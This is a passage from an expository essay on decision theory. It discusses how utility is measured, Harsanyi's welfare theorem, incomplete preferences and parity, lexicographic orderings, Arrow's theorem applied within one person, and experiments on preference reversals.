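Thirty-four of the students also gave certainty equivalents for gambles, the traditional way of measuring utility. On average, they valued a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the top amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs at about 13,300 francs. Expected utility theory places this sum two thirds of the way up the scale, but the other method had placed about 18,000 francs there. Earlier studies suggest that people give a two-thirds chance a weight of only about 0.51. With that correction, 13,300 francs belongs about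 halfway up, close to the 14,244 in the table. Gambles with a one-third chance needed no correction, because people typically give that chance a weight of about one third.

After the correction, all four sets of measurements agreed. Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite a study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder that found similar agreement for the proportion of time spent with migraine. These results support the view that people use one scale of value for money both to judge improvements and to choose gambles, and that weighting explains much of their remaining caution.

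The evidence is suggestive but limited. With so few students, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, particularly as the direct judgements were always higher. Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute the higher judgements to students giving too much weight to the first step, to which they compared all the others. They applied the same weighting function to everyone, and their analyses of individual students gave no significant results. They also suggest that in the first method, a student may simply judge how strongly she prefers each new amount to the last. The two methods would then agree because they involve nearly the same judgement, which makes the main result less surprising. The certainty equivalents are a better test because their format differs, but for the two-thirds gambles the agreement depends on a weight taken from other experiments.

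### Is there a fact about how much an outcome matters?

Even if the two scales agree, there is still a question about what makes either of them correct. Realists say that utility corresponds to something in the agent, such as the strength of her desires. Formalists say that the numbers are only a convenient way to represent her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this disagreement from one about evidence. Constructivists hold that an agent's preferences define her utilities, so nothing else could show that the numbers are wrong. Their opponents allow other evidence, including the agent's introspection. A constructivist can still be a realist, by holding that strength of desire is real but consists in a pattern of preferences.

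*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a reason to connect utility with choice. If someone's utility for a proposition is 5, some fact that isn't a number must make that correct. The text points out that we usually attribute desires to people to explain what they do. For example, if a person gets out of bed although she would like to stay there, we say her sense of duty was stronger than her desire to sleep.

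But the same choice can have different explanations. Stefánsson and Bradley discuss a case from the philosopher Bengt Hansson in *What is Risk Aversion?*. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he loves, and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is averse to risk. The gambler replies that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk and has no use for a second or third copy. Another person might refuse the same gamble because he dislikes risk, yet both refusals give the same concave utility function for copies of the book.

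A formalist can answer that the theory is meant to represent choices, and that the two people choose alike. Stefánsson and Bradley think the theory should do more than that. We often want to explain a person's choice by saying that the option had the highest expected utility for her, and a summary of her choices can't explain them. An adviser who uses utilities to recommend a choice also needs them to exist before the person chooses. A constructivist can partly answer that the adviser can infer the utilities from simple choices and apply them to a complicated one. But the inference is reliable only if the simple choices reflect the same thing as the complicated one, and Hansson's example shows how they might not.

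The answer also affects the dispute between Buchak and Pettigrew over whether Rhoda's caution belongs in a weighting function or in her utilities. A formalist sees these as two ways of recording the same choices, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. A realist thinks at most one of them correctly describes what Rhoda wants, and so needs evidence other than her choices between gambles. The direct judgements made by Abdellaoui's students are one possible example.

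### Adding up welfare

Whether utility measures how much things matter has practical consequences for adding up the welfare of a group. In *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, John Harsanyi (1953) argued that cardinal utility rests on the same principle in both fields. Someone who judges a distribution of income impartially can imagine having an equal chance of being in anyone's position. If she maximises expected utility, she will rank societies by the average utility of their members.

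In 1955, Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the preferences used to judge what is best for society do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the social utility of an option must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can be positive. He took these results to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total or average of people's well-being.

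The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilitarians want to add up well-being, and that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not measure it. Suppose that well-being can be measured without gambles, and that two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. One policy gives each person a well-being of 36, and another gives one person 100 and the other 0.

| Policy | Total well-being | Sum of utilities |
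|---|---|---|
| 36 each | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

A utilitarian who adds up well-being chooses the unequal policy, while Harsanyi's sum favours the equal one. The theorem applies because both people satisfy all the axioms, but its sum is not the sum of well-being. John Weymark developed Sen's objection formally in 1991. One could represent the same two people's preferences by the squares of their utilities, and the social ranking would then use the sum of the square roots of those numbers. The theorem yields a plain sum only because it uses the representation in which a lottery's value to each person is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

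Harsanyi replied that his utilities exclude any pleasure or dislike of gambling itself, so a person's willingness to take risks for an outcome shows how important it is to them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the two people in the example are cautious about their own well-being without enjoying or fearing gambling itself, and the axioms allow that. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has defended Harsanyi differently, by denying that "well-being" referred to one exact quantity before theorists made it precise. If nothing settles whether a person's well-being is 36 or 6, except perhaps the risks they would take, then Sen's square root relates a meaningful scale to one with no independent meaning. This gives constructivists an answer to Sen, but it isn't available to realists who believe in a scale of well-being that doesn't depend on gambles.

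Even if the utilities measure well-being, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so the weights have to come from comparisons between people, and we can't derive those comparisons from their own preferences.

Weighted probabilities complicate the argument further. Suppose an impartial judge has Rhoda's weighting function, counts well-being directly as utility, and has an equal chance of being either person. She values the unequal policy at (½)² × 100 = 25 and the equal policy at 36, so she also chooses equality, but she does so by giving extra weight to the worse-off position, not by adding up curved utilities. If people do weight probabilities, a government that infers their utilities from gambles without correcting for this weighting will misjudge how much money matters to them. The uncorrected two-thirds gambles imply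 that raising one of the French students from 5,000 to 13,300 francs would achieve two thirds of the benefit of raising them to 26,800, while the students' direct judgements imply it would achieve less than half.

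## What if some options cannot be ranked against each other?

A utility scale, whether it comes from gambles or from direct judgements, requires a person who can compare the options on it. The completeness axiom assumes this ability: for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But some choices seem to fit neither description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is choosing between a career in the military and one as a priest. She doesn't prefer either, but she isn't indifferent in the way she would be between two copies of the same newspaper.

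### The small-improvement argument

Let A be the military career, B the priesthood, and A⁺ the same military career with a slightly higher salary. The argument has three premises:

1. She prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. She prefers A⁺ to A.
3. She does not prefer A⁺ to B.

Suppose she were indifferent between A and B. She prefers A⁺ to A, so transitivity would require her to prefer A⁺ to B. She doesn't, so she is not indifferent between A and B. By the first premise she doesn't prefer either of them, so completeness fails.

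The argument works because even the slightest improvement ends indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent. The two careers differ in so many ways that a small raise does not decide between them, although a very large one might.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named the argument, but it is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz later applied it to the value of two careers, lawyer and clarinettist, rather than to someone's preferences. Economists usually ask whether preferences are complete, while ethicists usually ask whether the relation "better than" is complete.

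Counting every absence of preference as indifference would save completeness, but indifference would then no longer be transitive, and no utility function could represent it. A and A⁺ would both need the same utility as B, although A⁺ is better than A. Unlike the tea drinker who can't taste one extra gram of sugar, the person choosing a career notices the small improvement and wants it.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

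Perhaps she has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. She can then treat her own values as uncertain. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the military career is worth 10 to her and the priesthood 8, or the other way round. Both careers have an expected utility of 9, so a raise worth 0.1 should decide the matter. If the expected utilities differ, she should have chosen before anyone mentioned a raise. To explain why she still hesitates, a defender of this view has to add that she can't calculate the expected utilities because she doesn't know her own probabilities well enough.

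A deeper objection is that people can still hesitate when they have full information. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined judges comparing a novelist with two poets, one of whom is slightly better than the other, and finding the novelist neither better nor worse than either poet. He thought the imprecision in such comparisons was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Similarly, someone who has spent ten years in each career may still be unable to rank them. If so, it is hard to say what hidden fact about her would make one ranking correct.

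John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness in "better than". A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs wouldn't settle it. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the military career is better than the priesthood. If so, the premises of the small-improvement argument are not plainly true, and they don't establish its conclusion.

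Broome also argues that if a comparison involves vagueness, the options cannot fail to be ranked in any other way. Suppose we compare the priesthood with a series of military careers with rising salaries. The worst paid is clearly worse than the priesthood and the best paid is clearly better. Suppose also that for the careers in between, it is false that either option is better and false that they are equally good. The upper boundary of this middle zone would surely be vague. Near it, there would be salaries at which it is false that the priesthood is better, and unsettled whether the military career is. But Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The military career would therefore be better at those salaries, which leaves nothing unsettled. The boundary would have to be sharp, with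 a single extra dollar of salary enough to make the military career better. Broome concludes that the whole middle zone is vague.

The collapsing principle is the weak point of the argument, because it turns a slight asymmetry into a definite verdict. Critics have offered many counterexamples, which weaken the argument according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also presents a formal model in which some comparisons are vague and others fail outright. Other defenders of vagueness don't need the principle, arguing instead that because everyone already accepts that words are vague, explaining hard choices by vagueness is simpler than adding a new kind of relation.

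Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness, but she argues that hard choices differ from borderline cases. If we stipulate that a man with fewer than 10,000 hairs is bald, no question remains about whether he is bald. But if we stipulate that the military career counts as "the better career", we still have to work out which life to choose.

Raz thinks the careers are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. Chang replies with the chaining argument, which compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A bad enough sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. If he improved in small steps, he would eventually be as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is more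 creative and they are too different to be equally creative, she concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

The chaining argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague in the same way, so the plausibility of each small step doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Rabinowicz defines parity without adding a fourth kind of preference. On his definition, two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

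If the explanation is ignorance, the agent still has a single utility function, though she doesn't know what it is. If it is vagueness, there are several candidates, and nothing determines which is hers. Incomparability and parity both imply that no single function is correct.

### Looking for missing preferences

Most experiments can't detect a missing preference, because participants have to choose something and the experimenter records the choice as a preference. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by turning the small-improvement argument into a test. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A held 100 balls in known proportions, which changed from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 decisions.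 In each decision, a participant could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

Each change of five balls makes Urn A slightly better or worse. Someone who attaches a single probability to winning with Urn B can therefore be indifferent for at most one composition of Urn A. Yet 48 per cent of the participants ticked the indifference option at least twice, and most of them did so in consecutive decisions. Carelessness about small differences is not a good explanation, because only 10 per cent of another group ticked indifference more than once when choosing between Urn A and a sure €7.50.

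Nonlinear probability weighting could also produce the pattern if a participant's weighting function were so flat that neighbouring compositions felt the same. Cettolin and Riedl calculated that the curvature parameter in Prelec's function would have to be 0.2 or lower for this to happen. Among the 17 participants who ticked the option repeatedly, the parameter averaged 0.39, and only 3 had values that low.

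A third group could win €20 instead of €15 from Urn B. Suppose someone thinks the chance of winning with Urn B is somewhere between 33 and 47 per cent. With equal prizes, they can't rank the urns when Urn A offers 35, 40 or 45 per cent. If Urn B's prize is a third larger and utility equals money, the range rises to 44–63 per cent. Participants' use of the indifference option shifted upward in this way. But the samples were small because Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who had chosen a plainly worse urn in the first or last decision, which cut the original group from 55 to 35. They report similar results with everyone included.

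Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* that when an experiment lets undecided participants leave the choice to a random device, some may do so because they like randomising, particularly when the odds are unknown. They instead asked 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles and offered four answers: rank the first higher, rank the second higher, rank them exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. The gambles paid different sums depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants knew that an algorithm would use their answers to predict which of two other gambles they preferred, and that they might be paid according to the predicted one. The algorithm ignored "don't know" answers, so people who could not rank a pair had a reason to say so.

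In this experiment, 39 per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but it made up only 2 to 3 per cent of all answers, compared with about 5 per cent for exact ties. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people mostly lacked a precise attitude to risk. Uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main cause. Of the participants who were sure of their estimate of the odds, 36 per cent still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The share was also about the same in a version with stated probabilities. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76 per cent of participants gave the answer at least once.

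The same people also answered every question in a format that forced them to choose. Ninety-five per cent reversed at least one definite preference between the two formats. Reversals were most common on questions where other participants said they didn't know, which suggests people have more gaps in their preferences than they report. But some reversals are probably errors, and with 50 comparisons per person, even rare errors would affect most people at least once.

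These experiments separate missing preferences from indifference, but they can't show which of the four explanations is correct. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had said "don't know", 75 per cent answered that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which suggests that they had a ranking but didn't know what it was. Another 17 per cent said that they didn't know how to compare the gambles, which sounds more like incomparability.

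### Several utility functions instead of one

Missing preferences interfere with the standard gamble, which finds a utility by varying a chance. The traveller may prefer Bangkok to a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam while the chance of Cardiff is below 60 per cent, prefer the gamble once that chance is above 80 per cent, and have no preference in between. No single chance makes her indifferent, so the continuity axiom in its usual form fails as well. But two utility functions together describe her preferences exactly. One gives Bangkok a utility of 0.6 and the other 0.8, and she prefers an option when both functions rank it higher.

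The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how much of expected utility theory survives without completeness. With a suitably weakened continuity axiom, there is still a utility function u that respects the agent's preferences in one direction:

if A ≻ B, then EU(A) > EU(B), and if A ∼ B, then EU(A) = EU(B).

The reverse need not hold. If A has a higher expected utility than B, the agent may prefer A, or it may have no preference between them. So u never contradicts the agent's preferences, but it also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't.

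Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok filled this gap in 2004 with a multi-utility representation, which uses a set U of utility functions:

A ≽ B if and only if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's for every u in U.

Here is an example with two functions, along with their average.

| Career | u₁ | u₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Military with a raise | 11 | 3 | 7 |
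| Priesthood | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

Both functions rank the military career with a raise above the one without, so the agent prefers it. One function ranks the priesthood above both military careers and the other ranks it below both, so the agent has no preference between the priesthood and either military career. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The average of the two functions is one of Aumann's functions, because it ranks the military career with the raise above the one without. But it also ranks the priesthood between the two military careers. An observer who had only this function would wrongly conclude that the raise made the military career better than the priesthood.

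The table also fits Chang's definition of parity. She counts two things as on a par if the difference in their value is positive on some legitimate ways of measuring it and negative on others. The military career scores 6 more than the priesthood on u₁ and 7 less on u₂.

If the gap is in the agent's beliefs instead, as in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, a theory can keep a single utility function and use a set of probabilities. In the theory of the economist Truman Bewley, an agent prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Nielsen and Rigotti note that a later theory, by Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni, combines a set of utility functions with a set of probabilities and covers both kinds of gap.

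### Choosing without a complete ranking

When the functions disagree, an agent can't simply choose the option with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, under which an option is permissible if it is best on at least one function in the set. Aumann suggested a weaker rule, maximality, under which an option is permissible if the agent doesn't prefer any other available option to it. The rules can differ when there are three options. Suppose the person choosing a career could also become an army chaplain.

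| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 10 | 2 |
| Priesthood | 4 | 9 |
| Army chaplain | 6 | 5 |

All three careers are maximal. The chaplaincy beats the priesthood on u₁ and the military career on u₂, so she prefers neither to the chaplaincy. But the chaplaincy is never the best of the three, so it is not E-admissible. A supporter of maximality can point out that there is no career she should prefer to the chaplaincy. A supporter of E-admissibility can reply that if she chooses the chaplaincy, she will find that she should have chosen another career, however she resolves her doubts.

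A coin toss between the military career and the priesthood is worth 7 on u₁ and 5.5 on u₂, more than the chaplaincy on both. If she is willing to let a coin decide, the chaplaincy is no longer maximal either.

E-admissibility can give different answers for two equally accurate descriptions of the same preferences. Suppose the chaplaincy were a better compromise, worth 8 on u₁ and 7 on u₂. It would still not be best on either function, but it would be best on their average, with 7.5 against 6 for the military career and 6.5 for the priesthood. Adding the average to the set changes none of her preferences, because whenever u₁ and u₂ rank two options the same way, so does their average. Yet the rule permits this chaplaincy only if we add the average. The natural fix is to include all weighted averages of the functions. The improved chaplaincy is then E-admissible, while the original one still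 isn't, since no weighted average makes it best. With that change, and if she can also choose between careers by tossing coins with any odds, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same careers.

A third rule forbids an option only if its highest value is below another option's lowest. It is too permissive, because it would let her turn down the raise. The military career's highest value is 10 without the raise, and its lowest value is 3 with the raise.

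An agent with incomplete preferences can follow any of these rules and appear to have complete ones. For example, if it always maximises the average of u₁ and u₂, its choices are all permissible and consistent with each other. If it chooses differently on different occasions, it may swap the military career with the raise for the priesthood, then swap the priesthood for the military career without the raise. This is why critics say that such agents can be exploited.

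### Hare's two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem for agents who have no preference between two options, even when one is slightly improved. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* illustrates it with a skiing holiday in the Alps and a week at the beach. You prefer neither holiday to the other, and adding $20 to one of them wouldn't change that. A coin toss decided which holiday voucher went into which of two closed boxes, and someone then added $20 to the first box. You may take one box.

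| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Second box | Beach | Skiing |

There is an argument that you must take the first box. Before anyone added the money, each box gave an even chance of either holiday, so you should have been indifferent between them. The money improves the first box whichever way the coin landed. Since the boxes were equally good before, the first should now be better than the second.

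The multi-utility representation gives the same answer. Let skiing and the beach have the same utilities on u₁ and u₂ as the military career and the priesthood, respectively, and let $20 add 1 on both functions. The first box is worth 8 on u₁ and 6.5 on u₂, and the second is worth 7 and 5.5. Both functions rank the first box higher, so E-admissibility and maximality both require you to take it.

The argument for saying no is based instead on the prizes themselves. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and if it landed tails, between the beach with $20 and skiing. You have no preference in either case. So you know that if you could see into both boxes, you would not prefer the contents of the first. It seems strange for rationality to require a preference that you know you would lose by learning more. According to Doody, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield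 worries that such a requirement goes beyond what we care about, which is getting things of value.

Hare formulated a rule called deferentialism that permits either box. For each way the coin might have landed, it lets you judge an option by whichever utility function favours it most. For the second box, you use u₂ if the coin landed heads, when the box contains the beach holiday, and u₁ if it landed tails, when it contains skiing. If the two functions share a zero and unit, the second box is then worth (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5 and the first only (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Swapping the two functions favours the first box, so both boxes are permissible.

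The argument against the requirement resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, but that principle extends a preference from the separate cases to the choice as a whole, and here you have no preference in the separate cases. Not preferring the first box means only that you can't rank the two. If preferences were complete, it would mean that the second box was at least as good, and Savage's reasoning would apply.

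Hare himself cautiously holds that you should take the money. Anything you can say for the second box, such as that it may contain the skiing holiday, is equally true of the first. The certain $20 is a reason to choose the first box, and no corresponding reason favours the second. This argument seems strong, because anyone who rejects it has to care about how the prizes in the two boxes are matched. If the coin had put the same holiday in both boxes, your chances of each holiday would be the same as they are now and you would still receive only one box, but everyone would agree that you should take the one with the money.

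Opponents can answer that the matching matters because it determines whether you know that one box contains something you prefer. Doody argues that the underlying disagreement is about how to judge an option. One side considers only the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while the other also wants your attitude to the options to fit what you know about how their actual outcomes compare.

Whether you should take the $20 also depends on why you lack a preference between the holidays. If you have a ranking but don't know what it is, the $20 gives the first box a higher expected utility than the second on any ranking you might have. If your preferences are vague, the first box has the higher expected utility on every way of making them precise. In both cases, you should take the money. Only someone who thinks the holidays are incomparable or on a par can say that you may leave it, and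 they must then accept that a set of utility functions over lotteries doesn't fully describe what an agent may choose.

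## Can a single utility function fail to exist for other reasons?

An agent can rank every pair of options, without any cycles, and still have no utility function. Another agent may have several values that each rank the options clearly, but no good way to combine them. And some people's rankings seem to change depending on how they are asked.

### Strict priority

Suppose a person prefers whichever job leaves her more free time, and cares whether the office has a window only when two jobs leave the same amount. She would take a windowless job over one with a window for one extra second of free time a week. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary also uses the second letter to order words only when the first letters match. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but if free time can be any real number of hours, no function can give every job a number so that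 better jobs get higher numbers.

The economist Gérard Debreu gave an example of this kind in 1954. The proof in Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* assumes that such a function u exists and derives a contradiction:

1. For every amount of free time t, the job with a window gets a higher number than the job without one. The two numbers mark out an interval on the number line.
2. Intervals for different amounts never overlap. If s is more than t, even the windowless job with s hours beats the job with t hours and a window, so the whole interval for s lies above the interval for t.
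3. Every interval contains a rational number, which is a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one from each interval. Different amounts of free time then get different fractions.
4. One can put all the fractions in a list. But no list contains every real number, because for any list one can write down a number that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second entry in its second, and so on. There are too few fractions to give each amount of free time its own, so u can't exist.

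The proof needs a continuum of options. If free time comes in whole hours, she can count a window as half an hour, and the total is a utility function. Dean shows that any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if the options can be put in a list. The numbers can be assigned one at a time, since there is always room for a new number between two earlier ones. A utility function also exists on a continuum of bundles of goods if preferences never jump. Hers do jump, because she prefers any windowless job with more than 30 free hours to a 30-hour job with a window, but at exactly 30 hours she prefers the job with the window.

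Even with only three outcomes, there is a continuum of gambles, because probabilities can vary continuously. Suppose an agent choosing among lotteries over death, nothing and $10 always picks the one with the lowest chance of death, and uses the chance of $10 only to break ties. Debreu's argument applies, with the chance of survival in place of free time. The agent's preferences also violate the continuity axiom, because getting nothing for certain is worse than getting $10 for certain but better than any gamble between $10 and death.

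The usual repair is to give each outcome a list, or vector, of utilities. Here death could have (0, 0), nothing (1, 0) and $10 (1, 1). The agent averages each entry using the ordinary probabilities, compares lotteries by the first entry, and uses the second only to break ties. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that this works for every agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, though the list may have to be infinitely long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions vectors as one way to handle outcomes of infinite value. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) corrects a finance textbook that had derived a utility function from completeness and transitivity alone, and points out that even infinite lists can't represent some rankings that satisfy those two axioms.

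Vectors preserve the averaging rule, but they lead to extreme choices under risk. This agent would give up any prize to lower its chance of death by one in a trillion. Since almost everything it could do changes that chance slightly, two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the second value hardly ever affects what it does.

One might let the agent ignore differences in risk below one in a million. But then consider these options:

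| Option | Chance of death | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | $0 |
| Y | 0.6 in a million | $10 |
| Z | 1.2 in a million | $20 |

The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because in each case it ignores the difference in risk and takes the money. It also prefers X to Z, because the difference in risk between those two is too large to ignore. No utility function, and no list of utilities, can represent these cyclic preferences. A better solution is to make death very bad but not infinitely worse than missing $10. An agent that considers death ten million times as bad will accept a risk of up to about one in ten million for $10. It satisfies continuity and has an ordinary utility function, but it no longer gives survival strict priority.

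### Arrow's theorem within one person

Someone who does not put one value ahead of the rest has to combine them in some other way. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining several people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem also applies to one person if we replace the people with her values. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate the conditions for words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several dimensions. For a person with several values, they are:

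- The procedure uses only the order in which each value ranks the options.
- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- The procedure works for every combination of rankings that the values might give.
- If every value ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking. This is the weak Pareto condition.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how the values rank those two. Arrow's name for this is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it has nothing to do with the independence axiom for lotteries.
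- No value is a dictator, meaning that no value gets its way whenever it ranks one option above another.

With at least three options and a finite number of values, no procedure meets all six conditions. An agent with strict priorities over a few options violates only the last condition, because its most important value is a dictator.

Majority voting among values shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose a traveller cares about art, food and quiet:

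| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| Food | Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| Quiet | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Bangkok |

Amsterdam beats Bangkok on art and quiet, Bangkok beats Cardiff on art and food, and Cardiff beats Amsterdam on food and quiet. If she prefers whichever city wins on most of these values, her preferences form a cycle. Giving the values unequal numbers of votes doesn't remove the cycle as long as each has less than half, because any two still form a majority. If one value has more than half the votes, it alone decides every comparison.

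The mathematician Kenneth May thought that people do choose this way. He argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that utility theory, cardinal or ordinal, cannot describe many actual preferences even approximately. He asked 62 students to compare three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of the students had cyclical preferences. This shows that some people combine values badly, but it doesn't show that they have to.

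The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that the theorem applies to moral values within one person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, she argued that a moral value's ranking of given options is fixed, unlike a voter's, so a procedure for weighing such values need not work for every combination of rankings. The traveller will meet other cities, which may rank in any pattern on art, food and quiet, but the standard reading of Arrow's condition concerns different rankings of the same options. Other versions of the theorem apply to a single set of rankings, but they require the overall verdict to be the same for any two pairs of options that the values rank in the same pattern. The traveller can reject this requirement, because the difference in art might be large between one pair of cities and slight between another.

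Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986) also applied the theorem to an individual decision-maker, in a chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls.

Another possible response is to drop the Pareto condition, and Chang has argued that improving a life in one respect can make it worse overall. A life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning may become unbalanced, and so worse, if pleasure rises to 100. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz (2023) answer that if imbalance is bad, balance is itself one of the values. The change then makes the life better in one respect and worse in another, so it isn't a counterexample. Adding a value whenever a case didn't fit would make the condition empty, and redescribing the outcomes of gambles raises the same problem. To prevent this, Hedden and Muñoz require each value to be a genuine and distinct way of being good or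 bad. They also reject a stronger principle, under which an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and merely not worse in the others. If some values leave pairs of options unranked, that principle produces cycles too.

Alternatively, the traveller could prefer one city to another only when all her values agree. This avoids the cycle, but it makes her preferences incomplete, as discussed earlier, and she ranks none of the three cities above another.

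### Comparing amounts of different values

The most promising escape is to use more than the order in which each value ranks the options. Suppose the traveller can also score the cities:

| City | Art | Food | Quiet | Sum | Sum with food tripled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 26 | 180 |
| Bangkok | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 32 |
| Cardiff | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 105 |

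On each value, the scores rank the cities in the same order as before, but their sums put Amsterdam first, then Cardiff, then Bangkok, so there is no cycle. Amsterdam beats Cardiff, although two of the three values favour Cardiff, because Amsterdam's lead of 6 on art outweighs its deficits of 1 and 2 on the other two values.

Cardinal scores are not enough by themselves. If each value has its own arbitrary unit, the traveller could just as well triple all the food scores, which would put Bangkok first. Sen proved that Arrow's problem remains if each scale is cardinal but the scales can't be compared. The traveller also has to know how much better the food must be to make up for a given loss in art. With that information, a weighted sum meets the other conditions and gives her a utility function.

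Like the dispute over cardinal utility, this raises the question of whether there is any fact about how much one improvement matters compared with another. Observing her trade-offs can reveal the weights if she already has settled preferences between cities, but not if she is still trying to form them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the weights of most multidimensional adjectives are probably vague. If hers are too, many weighted sums are equally good candidates, though they may still give the same answer to some questions. For example, with the weights on art and quiet fixed at 1, Amsterdam comes first for any weight on food below 2.25.

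Some comparisons need less information. If every scale has a true zero and no negative scores, as with length or mass, she can multiply the scores. Tripling the food scores then triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But she still has to decide how much each value counts, which she sets by raising its scores to some power before multiplying.

She could even do without cardinal scales if she can apply the same grades to different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions, once we restate them for grades. A city with excellent art, good quiet and poor food would count as good. This requires "good" to mean the same level for food as for art, so the traveller still has to be able to compare her values with one another.

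### Preference reversals

The agents so far have had stable rankings, but in 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's rankings of bets depend on whether they choose between them or price them. Each pair of bets had a safer bet, with a good chance of a modest prize, and a long shot with a larger prize. Of 173 participants, 127 named a higher selling price for the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

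The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or a faulty design were to blame. In their 1979 experiment, one pair offered

a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1, or

an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

The average payouts are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. The table shows the results for the 46 participants who played for real money.

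| Bet chosen | Priced the chosen bet higher | Priced the other bet higher | Equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 26 | 69 | 4 |
| Long shot | 145 | 22 | 7 |

When playing for real money, people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 70 per cent of the time. The figure was 56 per cent among 44 others who played for no stakes, so real money did not remove the effect.

If a person's prices are her certainty equivalents, these answers form a cycle. She prefers the safer bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as, say, $5, prefers $5 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the safer bet. Neither expected utility nor rank-dependent utility allows this.

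But the prices may not be certainty equivalents. To encourage honest answers, Grether and Plott made a random offer for the bet. Participants sold it if the offer was at least their stated price, and otherwise played it. Naming a price therefore meant choosing a lottery whose possible outcomes were the offers and the bet. In the 1980s, Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, pointed out that an agent that violates the independence axiom may do best by naming a price other than the bet's certainty equivalent. An agent with rank-dependent utility and stable preferences could appear to reverse them.

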